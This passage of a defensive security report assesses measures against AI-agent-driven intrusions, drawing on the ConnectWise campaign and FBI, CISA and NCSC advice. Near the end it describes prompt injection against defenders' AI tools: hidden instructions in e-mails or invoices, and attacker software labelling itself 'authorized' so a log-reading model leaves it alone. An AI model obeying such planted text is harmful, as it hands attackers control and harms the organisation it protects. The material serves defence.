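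Codes can also give less protection against a fast attacker if the login page allows unlimited guesses. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, reports 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the ConnectWise attack, spread over many customers. Suppose an agent has the right password for one account and can guess six-digit codes at that rate. If the code changes every 30 seconds, the agent gets 1,450 guesses at each code, out of a million possibilities, and has a 75% chance of guessing right within eight hours. If the page allows only ten wrong guesses an hour, the chance over the same eight hours is below 0.01%.

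In the ConnectWise case, according to Todd, the attackers tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence for MFA in particular, because Todd doesn't say which accounts had it, and the users may have chosen good passwords. With only eight organisations, the result is also compatible with an underlying success rate of up to 37% per organisation.

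MFA on every employee's account would not have stopped the successful intrusion, which began on 15 October. It used ConnectWise's application identities, so no employee had to sign in. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) calls this "application credential abuse".

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access rights they need. This limits how far an intruder can move and how much data one stolen account exposes, but it doesn't keep intruders out.

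USI's form server had to accept documents from strangers, but it didn't necessarily have to keep them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it received 20 forms a day and moved them every night to an internal store that the form software could write to but not read. An intruder who stayed for eight days would see about 160 forms, compared with 8,000 if every form stayed on the server.

Least privilege can't help much where a program needs broad access. A backup service has to read everything it backs up, so whoever controls the service can read it too. An intruder who uses a flaw to gain full control of a server also bypasses the limits on ordinary accounts there, as happened on the music school's records server.

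Agents are good at finding excessive rights. The FBI describes intrusions in which agents listed more than 110,000 entries in the directory that Windows networks use for accounts and computers. A human intruder might overlook one forgotten administrator account among thousands, but an agent can check them all. But it can't use a right that nobody has, so removing excessive rights still helps if the company does it thoroughly.

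The same goes for security software on individual computers. It blocked the agents' attempts to reach the central servers in one of the FBI's cases, but the agents also looked for Windows machines without it. If 10 of a company's 200 computers lack the software, an intruder who picks a computer at random has a 5% chance of finding one of them, but an agent with a list of all 10 can go straight to one.

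### Alarms that wait for a person

The NCSC also advises companies to watch for unusual behaviour in accounts, applications and infrastructure, including changes in data volumes. For example, an alarm should go off if a form server that usually sends out a few pages at a time sends out thousands of documents. This monitoring can detect intruders who used a stolen password or an unknown flaw, because it depends on what they do after getting in.

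Agents are currently fairly easy to detect. The UK NCSC considers their activity noisy but warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth, according to Martin. The ConnectWise attack shows a problem with relying on noise. The 151,000 failed sign-ins were very conspicuous, but the successful route looked like a trusted application signing in. Microsoft's system records application sign-ins separately from user sign-ins, so a company that monitored only user sign-ins could have missed the break-in. Hogue-Spears recommends an alarm whenever a supplier's application signs in from outside the supplier's usual systems.

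Even a correct alarm helps little if nobody acts on it in time. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. In the earlier example, a program copies 8,000 files at 20 per second. If the alarm goes off after one minute and the system cuts the connection automatically, the intruder gets 1,200 files, or 15%. If a manager needs an hour to decide, the intruder has all 8,000 files more than 50 minutes before the connection is cut.

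At night, there may be no manager to ask. Microsoft, quoted by Burke, noted that agents can work around the clock, including weekends and holidays. If a company is staffed eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has a 67% chance of ending before anyone comes in.

A late response is still useful. If somebody at USI had read an alarm on the morning after the first known access on 9 November, the university could have prevented the access on the 17th and warned people a week earlier. If an intruder plans to sell access, closing the route within a day may make that access useless to the buyer.

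The American agencies respond differently to the shortage of time. The FBI wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. CISA wants organisations to authorise people in advance to carry out approved and tested steps without asking anyone. The FBI's approach is faster, but a false alarm could disconnect a hospital's patient records, and an attacker might trigger one on purpose. Organisations could sensibly revoke suspicious logins automatically, since users can sign in again, and leave shutting down vital systems to somebody on call.

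### Testing more often than once a year

A penetration test finds weaknesses that attackers could use at any stage of an attack. Somebody then has to fix them, because the test itself doesn't interrupt an attack. It can reveal problems that no patch covers, such as a password written into a company's own code, but it can't reveal that a criminal has already stolen a good password.

Tests also go out of date. Suppose a new weakness appears at a random time between two tests that are *T* days apart, and attackers would take *m* days on average to find it. If the time they need follows an exponential distribution, the chance that they find it before the next test is

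1 − (*m*/*T*)(1 − exp(−*T*/*m*))

If *m* is 60 days, this is 84% for yearly tests and 6% for weekly ones. Real results would be worse, because the calculation assumes that every test finds the weakness and that the company fixes it at once. But it shows why the FBI recommends automated testing. The NCSC asks for "regular" tests but doesn't say how often.

### The measures at each stage

The table rates each measure against an agent that works fast and changes methods. The ratings are judgements based on how each measure works, since nobody has published a comparison.

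| Measure | Finding the target | Getting in | Moving onward | Taking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Strong | Strong | Little effect | Little effect |
| Geo-blocking | Weak | Weak | None | None |
| Allow list | Strong | Strong, unless the intruder controls a listed address | Little effect | Little effect |
| MFA with codes | None | Good against stolen passwords, weak against real-time phishing | Some, if internal systems also require it | Little effect |
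| Passkeys | None | Strong against password theft, none against flaws that bypass the login | Some, if internal systems also require them | Little effect |
| Least privilege | None | None | Strong | Limits the amount |
| Detection with automatic response | Weak | Some | Strong if the alarm is early | Limits the amount |
| Detection that waits for a person | Weak | Weak | Weak against a fast attack | Weak against a fast attack |
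| Penetration tests | Find forgotten systems | Find flaws and weak passwords | Find routes between systems | Show what an intruder could reach |

If a public form has a flaw and no patch exists, the company can still take the form offline, limit what its server can reach and watch for unusual activity. MFA helps only if the flaw is behind the login. If an intruder has an employee's password, MFA and passkeys are the best defence, and an allow list, least privilege and detection can help if the intruder gets past the login. If the intruder has a supplier's application credentials, the company has to rely mainly on narrow permissions and alarms.

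### What the American agencies add

CISA's alert covers most of the Swiss list, including patching, but leaves out penetration tests and geo-blocking. It adds network segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in in one part doesn't give access to the rest. At the music school, segmentation could have kept computers on the home connection from reaching the records server, even if the server was unpatched.

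CISA also advises organisations to rehearse their response to an intrusion, practise preserving evidence and copy their logs to a separate system that intruders can't alter. Todd reports that in November the FBI warned ConnectWise customers not to start by deleting the affected applications, because that could destroy evidence. Without reliable logs, a victim may never find out whether an AI agent was involved. The Swiss list recommends detecting an intrusion but doesn't mention a response plan.

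The Swiss advice on MFA doesn't mention accounts for programs. The FBI's most useful addition is its advice to replace these accounts' permanent credentials with tokens that soon expire and permit only a specific task. A token that lasts an hour is useless to a criminal who buys it a week later, but an agent that steals it and uses it immediately still has most of the hour. ThreatRoundup also lists limits on how often anyone can call important interfaces, which would slow down an agent directly.

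The FBI also departs from usual practice by advising organisations to fix weaknesses on a path to critical systems or sensitive data before working through a general list of severe flaws. At the music school, this could have put the teacher's password and the unpatched records server among the first things to fix.

The FBI is also promoting faster responses through a 90-day campaign called Countershift (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). FBI director Kash Patel said the campaign aimed to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions more easily (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

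### Defenders' own agents

Defenders could use agents to test their systems every week and respond to attacks at night. Futurescot describes the UK NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain break-ins at machine speed. Red agents are closer to practical use because software for authorised testing already exists and a person can check the findings before anyone changes a system.

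Blue agents are harder to trust. Dave Chismon explains in the UK NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. He quotes a maxim from Halvar Flake, which ends "all defensive problems are political problems". An agent may find in a minute that an old server should go offline, but the department that uses it still has to agree. According to Martin, Chismon also considers autonomous defensive systems too immature to rely on.

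An attacker could also manipulate a defending agent. The FBI warns that hidden instructions in e-mails, invoices or customer requests can trick an organisation's AI tools into unauthorised actions. It therefore wants a person to approve any payment or settings change made by a tool that reads such material. A blue agent that reads security logs is also vulnerable, because attackers write some of the text in them. The FBI has seen attackers' software identify itself to servers with words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A language model might treat such a label as true and leave the intruder alone, or follow a hidden instruction to disconnect the wrong system.

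Automatic containment doesn't need a language model. A fixed rule can revoke an application's access if it signs in from an unknown address and starts copying thousands of files, whatever the application's name. An AI agent can then help staff work out what happened, without being able to shut anything down.
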